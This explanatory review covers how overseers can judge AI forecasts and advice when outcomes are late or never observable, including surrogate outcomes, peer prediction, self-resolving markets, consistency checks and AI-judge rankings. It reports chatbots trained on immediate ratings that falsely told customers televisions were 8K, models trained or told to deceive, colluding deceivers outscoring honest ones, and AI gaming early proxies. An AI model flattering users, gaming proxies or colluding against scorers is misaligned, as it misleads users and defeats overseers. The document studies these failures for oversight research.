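In the late 1980s, doctors gave the drugs encainide and flecainide to people who had survived a heart attack and had irregular heartbeats (arrhythmia). The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, and doctors expected this to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared the drugs with a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo (3.5%), according to Journal Watch. Two-thirds of the deaths were from arrhythmia.

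The review *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* describes a similar failure in intensive care. The drug 546C88 helped more patients with severe sepsis recover from shock within 72 hours, but it raised the death rate.

Choosing an early result that correlates well with the final one may not prevent such failures, because a correlation that sounds strong can leave most of the final result unexplained. If the correlation is 0.6, the early result explains 0.6², or 36%, of the variance in the final one. The typical error in predicting the final result is still √0.64, or 80%, of what it would be without the early result. If both results follow bell curves, whichever of two projects does better early also finishes ahead only about 70% of the time.

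A good score against the early result is weaker evidence still. Suppose an AI's ratings of business plans have a correlation of 0.5 with first-year results, which have a correlation of 0.6 with final results. If the ratings contain no information about the final result beyond what the first year shows, their correlation with it is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere in the range

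0.5 × 0.6 ± √((1 − 0.5²) × (1 − 0.6²))

or from −0.39 to +0.99. The AI could be nearly perfect, or it could systematically prefer plans that start well and then fail. To rule out a negative correlation from these figures alone, the overseer would need the ratings to have a correlation above 0.8 with first-year results.

### Short-range records and long-range forecasts

The obvious stand-in for a forecaster's accuracy on long-range questions is their accuracy on questions that resolve soon. A forecaster's record is informative over similar time spans. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found that forecasters' accuracy in one season of a tournament had an average correlation of 0.70 with their accuracy in the next. The correlation was only 0.13 for individual forecasts, so a good record helps identify good forecasters but is a weak guide to whether a particular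 forecast will be accurate.

It is harder to test whether such a record carries over to distant questions. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and subject experts, aimed partly to compare people's short-range accuracy with their forecasts of threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores forecasts on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, which covered AI progress, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons.

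| Question | Superforecasters | Subject experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance given to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | It did |
| Average chance given to the actual results on four measures of AI progress, including the Olympiad | 9.7% | 24.6% | – |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
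| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters about AI but more wrong about climate technology, and over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the many questions about slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of the participants' forecasts was substantially more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

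Short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of the risks up to 2100. The most accurate participants didn't share a distinctive view of those risks, so an overseer couldn't use their record to choose between high and low estimates. Short-range skill could still help with long-range forecasting, since nobody yet knows whose long-range estimates are right. The next group of questions resolves in 2030 and will show whether the people who were accurate over three years were also accurate over eight.

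A much smaller study, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023), already has 25-year results. It scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists were more accurate than other forecasters about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. They had no advantage on changes to national borders (0.097 against 0.092), where errors grew with the length of the forecast two and a half times as fast as they did for nuclear powers.

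This fits the idea that short-range skill lasts longer where it rests on real knowledge. But the comparison covers only two topics, with 15 specialists on nuclear weapons and nine on borders. Borders also changed more often. Over 25 years, 23% of the border questions resolved as "yes", compared with 12% of the nuclear ones. A forecaster who knew those rates and gave every question the same probability would score 0.17 on borders and 0.10 on nuclear weapons, so some of the faster growth in error comes from the questions themselves.

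Accuracy can also hold steady for years and then drop. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites a study by Fye and colleagues in which 38–39% of technology forecasts succeeded, both for one to five years ahead and for six to ten, but only 14% did for 11 years or more. An overseer with only the first ten years of results would not have seen the drop.

The practical response is to have the AI forecast the same subject over several periods, such as one, three and ten years, and to score the forecasts for each period separately as outcomes arrive. Results for the shorter periods can then support claims about forecasts of similar length, but not about the ten-year ones.

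### When an AI learns to raise the stand-in

An early result becomes less reliable when it is used to choose between systems. Suppose a developer tries 100 versions of an AI and keeps the one with the best early result. If the early results follow a bell curve, the winner's will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average. If the correlation between early and final results is 0.6, the winner's expected final result is only 1.5 standard deviations above average, so the early result exaggerates the gain.

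The loss can be greater if the AI finds a way to raise the early result without improving the final one. Athey and colleagues give the example of advertisements. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them often bought the product, so clicks predicted sales. Clickbait attracts clicks from people who have no interest in buying. Also measuring how long people spend on the website would expose some of this, but an AI trained on both measures could learn to raise both.

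In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a user's immediate satisfaction stands in for later results. Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which evaluators compare answers and training favours the ones they prefer. The evaluators usually judge an answer before anyone has acted on it, so they have to predict whether the advice will work out, and the AI's words influence that prediction.

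In the main experiment, a chatbot advised a simulated customer who was choosing among three products. The chatbot could see all the products' features, but the customer had to ask about them. Liang and colleagues scored the purchase from the customer's point of view. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked a required feature scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest suitable product scored 1.

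Training Llama-2-7B on immediate ratings steadily raised customer satisfaction, but the average purchase score fell below zero, meaning that customers would have done better, on average, to buy nothing. In one example, the chatbot told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the options had 8K resolution, although none did. A newer model, Llama-3-8B, also raised satisfaction while leaving customers worse off when advising on restaurants and university courses.

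Liang and colleagues then changed only the timing of the feedback. A larger model simulated what happened after the purchase, and the evaluator gave a rating after seeing the result. With this training, satisfaction and the purchase score rose together, and the chatbot admitted that none of the televisions were 8K. The chatbot trained with hindsight also did better in a separate study with human participants.

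The experiment used language models as the evaluators in training, and its chatbots were small and are now old, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in current systems. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues, based on how training works rather than new measurements, that the underlying problem remains because developers still collect feedback during the conversation and so reward what pleases people immediately.

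It is also easier to simulate hindsight about a television than about a five-year plan, because the simulator can look up whether the television has the required feature but would have to forecast how the plan would turn out. Liang and colleagues point out that the chatbot gains nothing by misleading the evaluator if the simulator doesn't see what the chatbot said. That removes the reward for flattery, but the chatbot would still learn any mistakes in the simulator's forecasts.

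A better stand-in can make optimisation safer. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared ways of choosing which customers to target to raise revenue over 18 months. Choosing them with a surrogate index did detectably better than the company's existing approach, but choosing them to maximise revenue in the first one to six months did not.

An overseer should still expect the link between early and late results to weaken once an AI trains on the early ones, because the link was learned from older projects that didn't involve such an AI. As a precaution, the overseer can keep some early measures out of training. Suppose the AI's projects meet more of their six-month targets after training, but customer complaints and repair costs, which weren't used in training, don't improve. The AI may have learned to meet the targets without making the projects better. The overseer should then stop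 using the old prediction rule and fit a new one once enough of the new projects have finished.

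## Scoring answers when no outcome will come

Some questions will never have an outcome that an early proxy could predict, such as how many people would have died in a pandemic under a policy that no government adopted. The overseer can still ask several AI systems the same question and compare their answers.

The simplest scheme pays participants whose answers match. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives an example of how this goes wrong. Someone labelling a photograph recognises an Iberian lynx but doubts that the other participant will. The labeller is more likely to be paid for writing just "lynx", so the species goes unreported. Lehmann reviews more than 25 schemes designed to do better.

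### Why honest answers pay under peer prediction

Peer prediction scores an answer by how well it helps to predict another participant's answer. One participant is the source and another is the target. A scorer, which can be a third AI model, estimates the probability of the target's answer before and after seeing the source's answer. The source earns

log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer)

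The score is positive if the source's answer made the target's answer look more likely. All the figures below use natural logarithms.

Suppose several AIs must say whether a policy would have raised employment. Before anyone looks at the evidence, yes and no are equally likely. Each AI then reads different evidence, which points to the right answer 80% of the time. Two honest AIs will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If the source says yes, the scorer raises its estimate of the chance that the target says yes from 50% to 68%. The source scores ln(0.68/0.5) ≈ 0.31 if the target says yes and ln(0.32/0.5) ≈ −0.45 if it says no.

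| What the source does while the others are honest | Average score |
|---|---|
| Reports what its evidence suggests | +0.07 |
| Says yes every time | −0.07 |
| Reports the opposite of what its evidence suggests | −0.21 |

Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, which means that no participant can expect to gain by answering dishonestly if everyone else is honest. The general proof assumes that all participants and the scorer share a prior, meaning they agree beforehand on how likely each combination of answers is. The scorer can then derive the correct probabilities for the target's answer from an honest answer, and the different probabilities it would derive from a false one never earn a higher logarithmic score on average.

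When everyone is honest, the average score equals the mutual information between the two answers, which measures how much knowing one helps predict the other. Altering the answers can't increase it, so no other equilibrium has a higher average score, but another can have the same one. If every AI swapped yes and no, and the scorer allowed for the swap, each answer would predict the others just as well as before, so false answers can score as high as true ones.

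### Peer prediction with language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied this score to language models. The scorer first reads three earlier questions with the source's and target's answers, so it can infer how the two models' answers relate. It then calculates how likely the target's exact words are, with and without the source's answer in view. Every participant takes a turn as source and as target.

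Qiu and colleagues used 37,079 questions from 85 fields, including mathematics, law and medicine. They used the known answers only to check the results. The participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and one copy had instructions to deceive. The scorer, SmolLM, had 135 million parameters.

To test the peer-prediction score as a training signal, the researchers first trained a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each of 120,000 pairs, which recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training on an AI judge's ratings recovered less, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. The same peer-prediction training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model, so the method seems to have restored truthfulness rather than added knowledge.

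A second set of experiments tested how well the scores distinguished honest answers from deceptive ones. AI judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction worked best when the size gap was large, including gaps of more than 100 times. Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the scorer to a juror. A weak juror has to rely on a witness's testimony, so honest testimony helps a lot and false testimony hurts a lot, while a capable juror can work out most of the answer alone and is little affected by either.

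Detecting deception is easier than detecting mistakes. The table shows how strongly scores from three methods correlated with whether an answer was correct, for participant models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters of the scorer or judge | Peer prediction | Consistency method | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
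| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

Correlations with a right-or-wrong result tend to be low, as Qiu and colleagues point out, so how the methods compare matters more than how large the correlations are. The largest judge gave the best result, while peer prediction with a scorer of that size tended to score wrong answers above right ones. An overseer who has a capable judge would do better to use it, and peer prediction is of most interest where no judge is nearly as capable as the system under test.

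Choosing a scorer is also difficult. When Qwen2.5-7B answered each question once honestly and once deceptively, a scorer with 0.5 billion parameters gave the honest answer the higher score on 80% of questions. Scorers with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters did so on 77% and 74%, but one with 3 billion did so on only 44%, which is worse than chance. An overseer could not have predicted this failure from the models' sizes. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several scorers on a small set of tasks with known answers.

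That recommendation assumes a scorer that works on checkable tasks will also work on uncheckable ones. The results by subject make this doubtful. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Questions about the effects of untried policies may have more in common with the humanities than with mathematics.

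All the models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and most of the deceptive ones had been told to deceive. But Qiu and colleagues found a similar pattern with a model that had learned to mislead people during ordinary training on human feedback.

Their main theorem also covers only participants who deviate alone. In one experiment with a 7-billion-parameter scorer, deceptive models earned higher scores than honest ones when at least two of the four participants were deceptive. A 0.36-billion-parameter scorer still scored honest answers higher when two participants were deceptive, but its results were mixed when three were.

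A second theorem doesn't assume a shared prior, but it requires varied groups of participants and scorers, far larger than those in these experiments. Suppose there are four possible answers, the participants' beliefs differ only mildly (the theorem's two measures of variation add up to 1), and the overseer wants 95% confidence that no participant can gain more than 0.1 by lying. By the theorem's formula, the overseer then needs 720 participants and 720 scorers. The permitted gain of 0.1 is still more than the 0.07 that an honest answer earned in the employment example. Smaller groups may work in practice, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

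### Forecasters who predict each other

People can learn to exploit peer prediction. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment in which online workers played a simple peer-prediction game for many rounds. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid more than the truth, while workers on a flat fee were more honest. But telling the truth took no effort in this game, which favoured the flat fee. A forecaster who has to spend hours on research may need a stronger incentive to do it well.

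*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad et al., 2021) proposes a simpler scheme. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, divides them into two groups that can't communicate, and asks each forecaster to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. If forecasters expect the other group to research the question carefully, their best strategy is to do the same.

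Forecasters may not expect one another to make an effort. If the question is how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, everyone could answer zero without doing any work and collect the full prize. Karger and colleagues show that, under a rule that pays only when all the forecasts match, this can't be an equilibrium if everyone knows that at least one participant always makes the effort.

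Forecasters may also ignore evidence they think the other group lacks. Large groups reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

To test the scheme on questions whose answers would soon be known, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 online participants in early June 2021 to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They randomly assigned participants to three groups, each with a different way to win a $100 bonus. One group competed on accuracy against the real outcomes, another competed on closeness to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters, and a control group entered a lottery. The table gives each group's median error on a standardised scale where lower is better.

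| Group | Error of the central forecast | Error across the full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Control (lottery) | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Scored against outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the central forecasts, reciprocal scoring did almost as well as scoring against real outcomes, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.40). On the full range, it produced about two-thirds of the improvement over the control group that outcome scoring did, and was significantly worse (p = 0.03).

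However, the experiment tested an easier version of the problem. The superforecasters' own prize depended on real outcomes, so the panel was a good proxy for the truth. Lehmann points out that this differs from two groups of similar skill predicting each other, which is the situation when no outcome will come. The result supports scoring ordinary forecasters against excellent ones, provided the overseer already knows who the excellent ones are.

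Karger and colleagues also tried the full scheme, with two teams of a dozen proven forecasters estimating US COVID-19 deaths under each of 11 policies and two combinations of policies. The teams' medians were fairly similar, which may mean that both teams were right or that both had read the same early research. Nobody can observe the deaths that would have occurred under policies the country didn't adopt.

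### Markets that settle on their own last forecast

In an ordinary prediction market, traders earn money by moving the market's forecast closer to what eventually happens. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, replace the outcome with the market's own final forecast. Participants arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. For a yes-or-no question, the organiser then pays each participant

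r × ln(new / old) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − new) / (1 − old))

where "old" is the forecast the participant found, "new" is the one they left, and r is the final forecast. Someone who moves the market from 50% to 60% earns 0.10 if it closes at 80% and loses 0.02 if it closes at 50%. If everyone simply repeats the same forecast, they all earn nothing, which makes lazy agreement less attractive than in schemes that pay for matching answers.

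The last participant's forecast can substitute for the true outcome because that person has seen everyone else's forecasts. But someone who arrives just before the close could profit by misleading the last participant. The organiser therefore pays the last few people a flat fee. Everyone else then reports early enough for later information to outweigh a false report.

The number of later participants needed depends on how much each person knows. If each participant has one private clue that points the right way 70% of the time, then under the formula in Srinivasan and colleagues, 45 later participants are enough to keep any participant's belief within one percentage point of the final forecast they expect. If the clues are right 90% of the time, 11 are enough. These are upper limits, so fewer might do. But the clues must be independent of each other given the truth, and an overseer would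 struggle to find even 11 AI models that learned from separate evidence.

*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) lists other assumptions that may fail, including that traders don't care what the answer is and that their forecasts don't affect events. The Zillow studies showed that published estimates can move asking prices, and a developer whose AI drew up a plan will care whether a market rates it highly. Such a developer would lose money in an ordinary market by pushing the forecast away from the truth, but could profit in a self-resolving one if the false forecast lasted until the market closed.

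Srinivasan and colleagues leave experiments to future work, but Lehmann describes two experiments on simpler designs that also settled on market prices. In the 2020 experiment, participants estimated the share of black balls in an urn, and self-resolving markets were as accurate as ordinary ones. However, few participants passed the comprehension check, so many may not have realised that the two markets differed. In the 2012 experiment, self-resolving markets did slightly worse than an ordinary one. That experiment had only 78 participants, and its self-resolving markets did no better than chance on yes-or-no questions, so participants had little knowledge for any market to combine.

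### When two models share an error

Suppose two AI models copy property values from the same database. A scorer given some of their earlier answers will predict that they agree. Given the first model's answer, it may raise the probability it assigns to the second model's answer from 0.5 to 0.9. The first model then scores ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59, whether the database is right or wrong. This doesn't contradict the theorem about honesty, because both models honestly report what they found.

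A common reply is to add more varied participants. To test this, suppose we ask whether each building is worth more than $10 million, and half of them are. The two copiers agree 90% of the time, but the database they copy is useless, so their answers are no better than coin tosses. The other models are each right 82% of the time and make independent mistakes, so any two of them agree 70% of the time. The table gives each model's average score over many buildings and all possible targets.

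| Number of independent models | Score of each copier | Score of each independent model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.092 | 0.041 |
| 5 | 0.061 | 0.055 |
| 6 | 0.053 | 0.059 |
| 20 | 0.018 | 0.074 |

With three independent models, the two useless copiers score more than twice as high as the independent models. The independent models score higher only when there are at least six of them. If the database were as accurate as the independent models, the copiers would always score higher, however many other models took part, because they would get the same credit for being right plus a bonus for their shared mistakes.

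Variety therefore helps only if the added models make independent mistakes. Qiu and colleagues repeated their deception test with models from three developers, and small scorers still separated honest answers from deceptive ones. This makes it less likely that the method was just detecting similar wording. But models from different developers can learn the same false claim from the same web pages, and the test didn't measure how often this happens.

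Another approach is to check some answers against real outcomes. Lehmann notes that honest reporting remains the best strategy as long as the overseer might check a given answer, even if they probably won't. For example, an organiser could ask for forecasts of whether ten studies will replicate, then repeat only one of the studies.

Such checks would quickly show that the useless database is unreliable. In a random audit of 60 buildings, the copiers would get about 30 right and each independent model about 49, a gap far too large to be chance. But if the database were right 75% of the time, the copiers would get about 45 right, and 60 checks could not reliably distinguish them from the independent models. For questions that never have an outcome, the overseer can check only similar questions that do, and the database might be less accurate on the questions that can't be checked.

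Lehmann describes Full Accuracy Scoring, which scores forecasts against outcomes where they exist and against the group's combined forecast where they don't. In data from two past tournaments, this method identified skilled forecasters better than their past records alone, especially while few questions had resolved. But the group-based scores predicted skill extremely well in one dataset and barely at all in the other, and Lehmann found no explanation for the difference. Lehmann calls the experimental evidence for such schemes "sparse and weak" and doesn't yet recommend them for policy or business.

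### Consistency checks

An overseer can also check whether a single AI's answers are consistent with each other. If the AI gives a 70% chance that an event will happen and a 45% chance that it won't, at least one number is wrong, because the two should add up to 100%. Similarly, an AI that gives a building a 60% chance of selling for over $10 million can't consistently give it a 70% chance of selling for over $12 million.

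*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures the size of a contradiction by how much a trader could be sure of winning from it. If the AI would buy or sell contracts at its own probabilities, each paying $1 if it comes true, the trader could sell it one of each for $0.70 + $0.45 = $1.15. Exactly one contract pays out, so the trader keeps $0.15 whatever happens. The paper's measure uses a market in which prices move as the trader trades, so the guaranteed profit is smaller. For an event and its opposite, with forecasts a and b, it is

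−2 × ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

Forecasts of 0.70 and 0.45 score 0.024, which fails the check because any score of 0.01 or more fails. The measure is stricter for forecasts near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 0.50 and 0.53 add up to 1.03 and score 0.001, which passes. Forecasts of 0.01 and 0.96 add up to 0.97, which is just as far from 1, but they score just over 0.01 and fail.

The overseer can run thousands of these checks on the day of the forecast, even for events decades away. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* reports that forecasters with more consistent answers also tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known. That result compares whole systems, and the link can be weak for individual answers. Qiu and colleagues tested a consistency method whose correlation with correctness ranged from −0.02 to 0.15, depending on the model that did the scoring.

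The link is limited partly because removing a contradiction fixes only a small part of the error. If the overseer replaces the forecasts of 0.70 and 0.45 with the nearest consistent pair, 0.625 and 0.375, the average Brier score improves by 0.0056 whether or not the event happens. But the corrected forecasts still score 0.14 if it happens and 0.39 if it doesn't, and the overseer can't tell from the check which score they will get.

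A system can also be perfectly consistent and badly wrong. If an AI gives every event either a 90% or a 10% chance, always gives the opposite event the remaining probability, and has no idea which events will happen, it passes every check of this kind and has a Brier score of 0.41. That is worse than always answering 50%, which also passes. More capable models probably tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which would explain the link between the two. Training a model only to be consistent could break that link, just as training on an early stand-in can.

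### When AI judges agree enough to publish a ranking

AI judges can also score answers without an outcome, and several judges can be checked against one another. *ValueBlindBench* (Chang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) gives a procedure for deciding whether judges of investment reasoning agree enough to justify publishing a ranking based on their scores.

They tested it on four AI systems that made cryptocurrency trading decisions. For each decision, a system received 60 minutes of prices, its current holdings and its risk limits, then chose its trades and explained them. Three AI judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 1,000 of these explanations from 1 to 5 on six qualities. All three judges were also among the four trading systems.

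The procedure measures agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 when judges agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. Larger disagreements count for more, so a 1 against a 5 counts 16 times as much as a 4 against a 5. Chang and colleagues averaged the figure over the three pairs of judges and fixed their thresholds before scoring began:

- **0.4 or more:** the researchers may publish the ranking.
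- **From 0.2 up to 0.4:** they may report a problem with the measurement, but no ranking.
- **Below 0.2:** they stop and investigate what went wrong.

Overall agreement was 0.72, well above the first threshold. Agreement on the six qualities ranged from 0.94 for whether the trades made sense together to 0.20 for awareness of limits on cash, position size and borrowing. Agreement on awareness of limits was too low to support any ranking on that quality.

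The judges disagreed partly because the scoring guide was vague. Chang and colleagues rewrote it to require explicit arithmetic, such as cash left after a trade, and had GPT-5.5 rescore 120 explanations. Qwen3 then replaced Claude as the leader on this quality. Only GPT-5.5 used the new guide, so nobody yet knows whether it would make the judges agree.

The procedure also tests whether a ranking depends on who is judging. Claude came first with each of the three judges, and stayed first when Chang and colleagues left out its own scores. The order of the other three systems changed from judge to judge, and their overall averages differed by less than 0.03 points. With a fourth judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the difference between two of them was not significant. Chang and colleagues therefore reported Claude as the winner and the other three as tied, whereas an ordinary leaderboard would have ranked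 all four.

They also planted 100 explanations to see what the judges rewarded. Fifty were long, confident and wrong, and the other 50 were correct but no longer than about 60 words.

| Type of explanation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.35 |
| Long, confident and wrong | 1.44 |
| Short and correct | 1.54 |

The judges caught the wrong explanations, but they scored the short, correct ones almost as low, 2.81 points below the ordinary ones. An overseer who chose an adviser by these scores could end up with the one that writes fuller memos. Chang and colleagues added a caveat to Claude's first place because of this result.

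Chang and colleagues describe the penalty as a threshold at about 60 words, but their other figures suggest that length can't be the only cause. Gemini's ordinary explanations were below that length 84% of the time, compared with 3% for GPT-5.5's. If being short lowered a score by 2.81 points, Gemini's average should have been about 2.3 points lower than GPT-5.5's, but the actual difference was 0.009. The planted explanations also contained no hedging, and one of the six qualities was how well an explanation handled uncertainty, so the judges may have been penalising the lack of hedging. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't fully separate the possible causes.

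The procedure never uses investment returns, and Chang and colleagues say that it doesn't measure investment skill. They add that using human experts wouldn't solve this problem, because experts too have to judge the reasoning before the returns arrive and may prefer a polished memo.

Judges who agree more often can be less reliable when they agree. Suppose three judges each decide whether an argument is sound, and each is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three agree on only 52% of arguments, but when they do agree they are right 98% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, they agree on every argument and are right only 80% of the time. Perfect judges would also agree on every argument, so an overseer can't distinguish them from judges with identical faults without some trusted labels, like those used earlier to correct an AI judge's scores.
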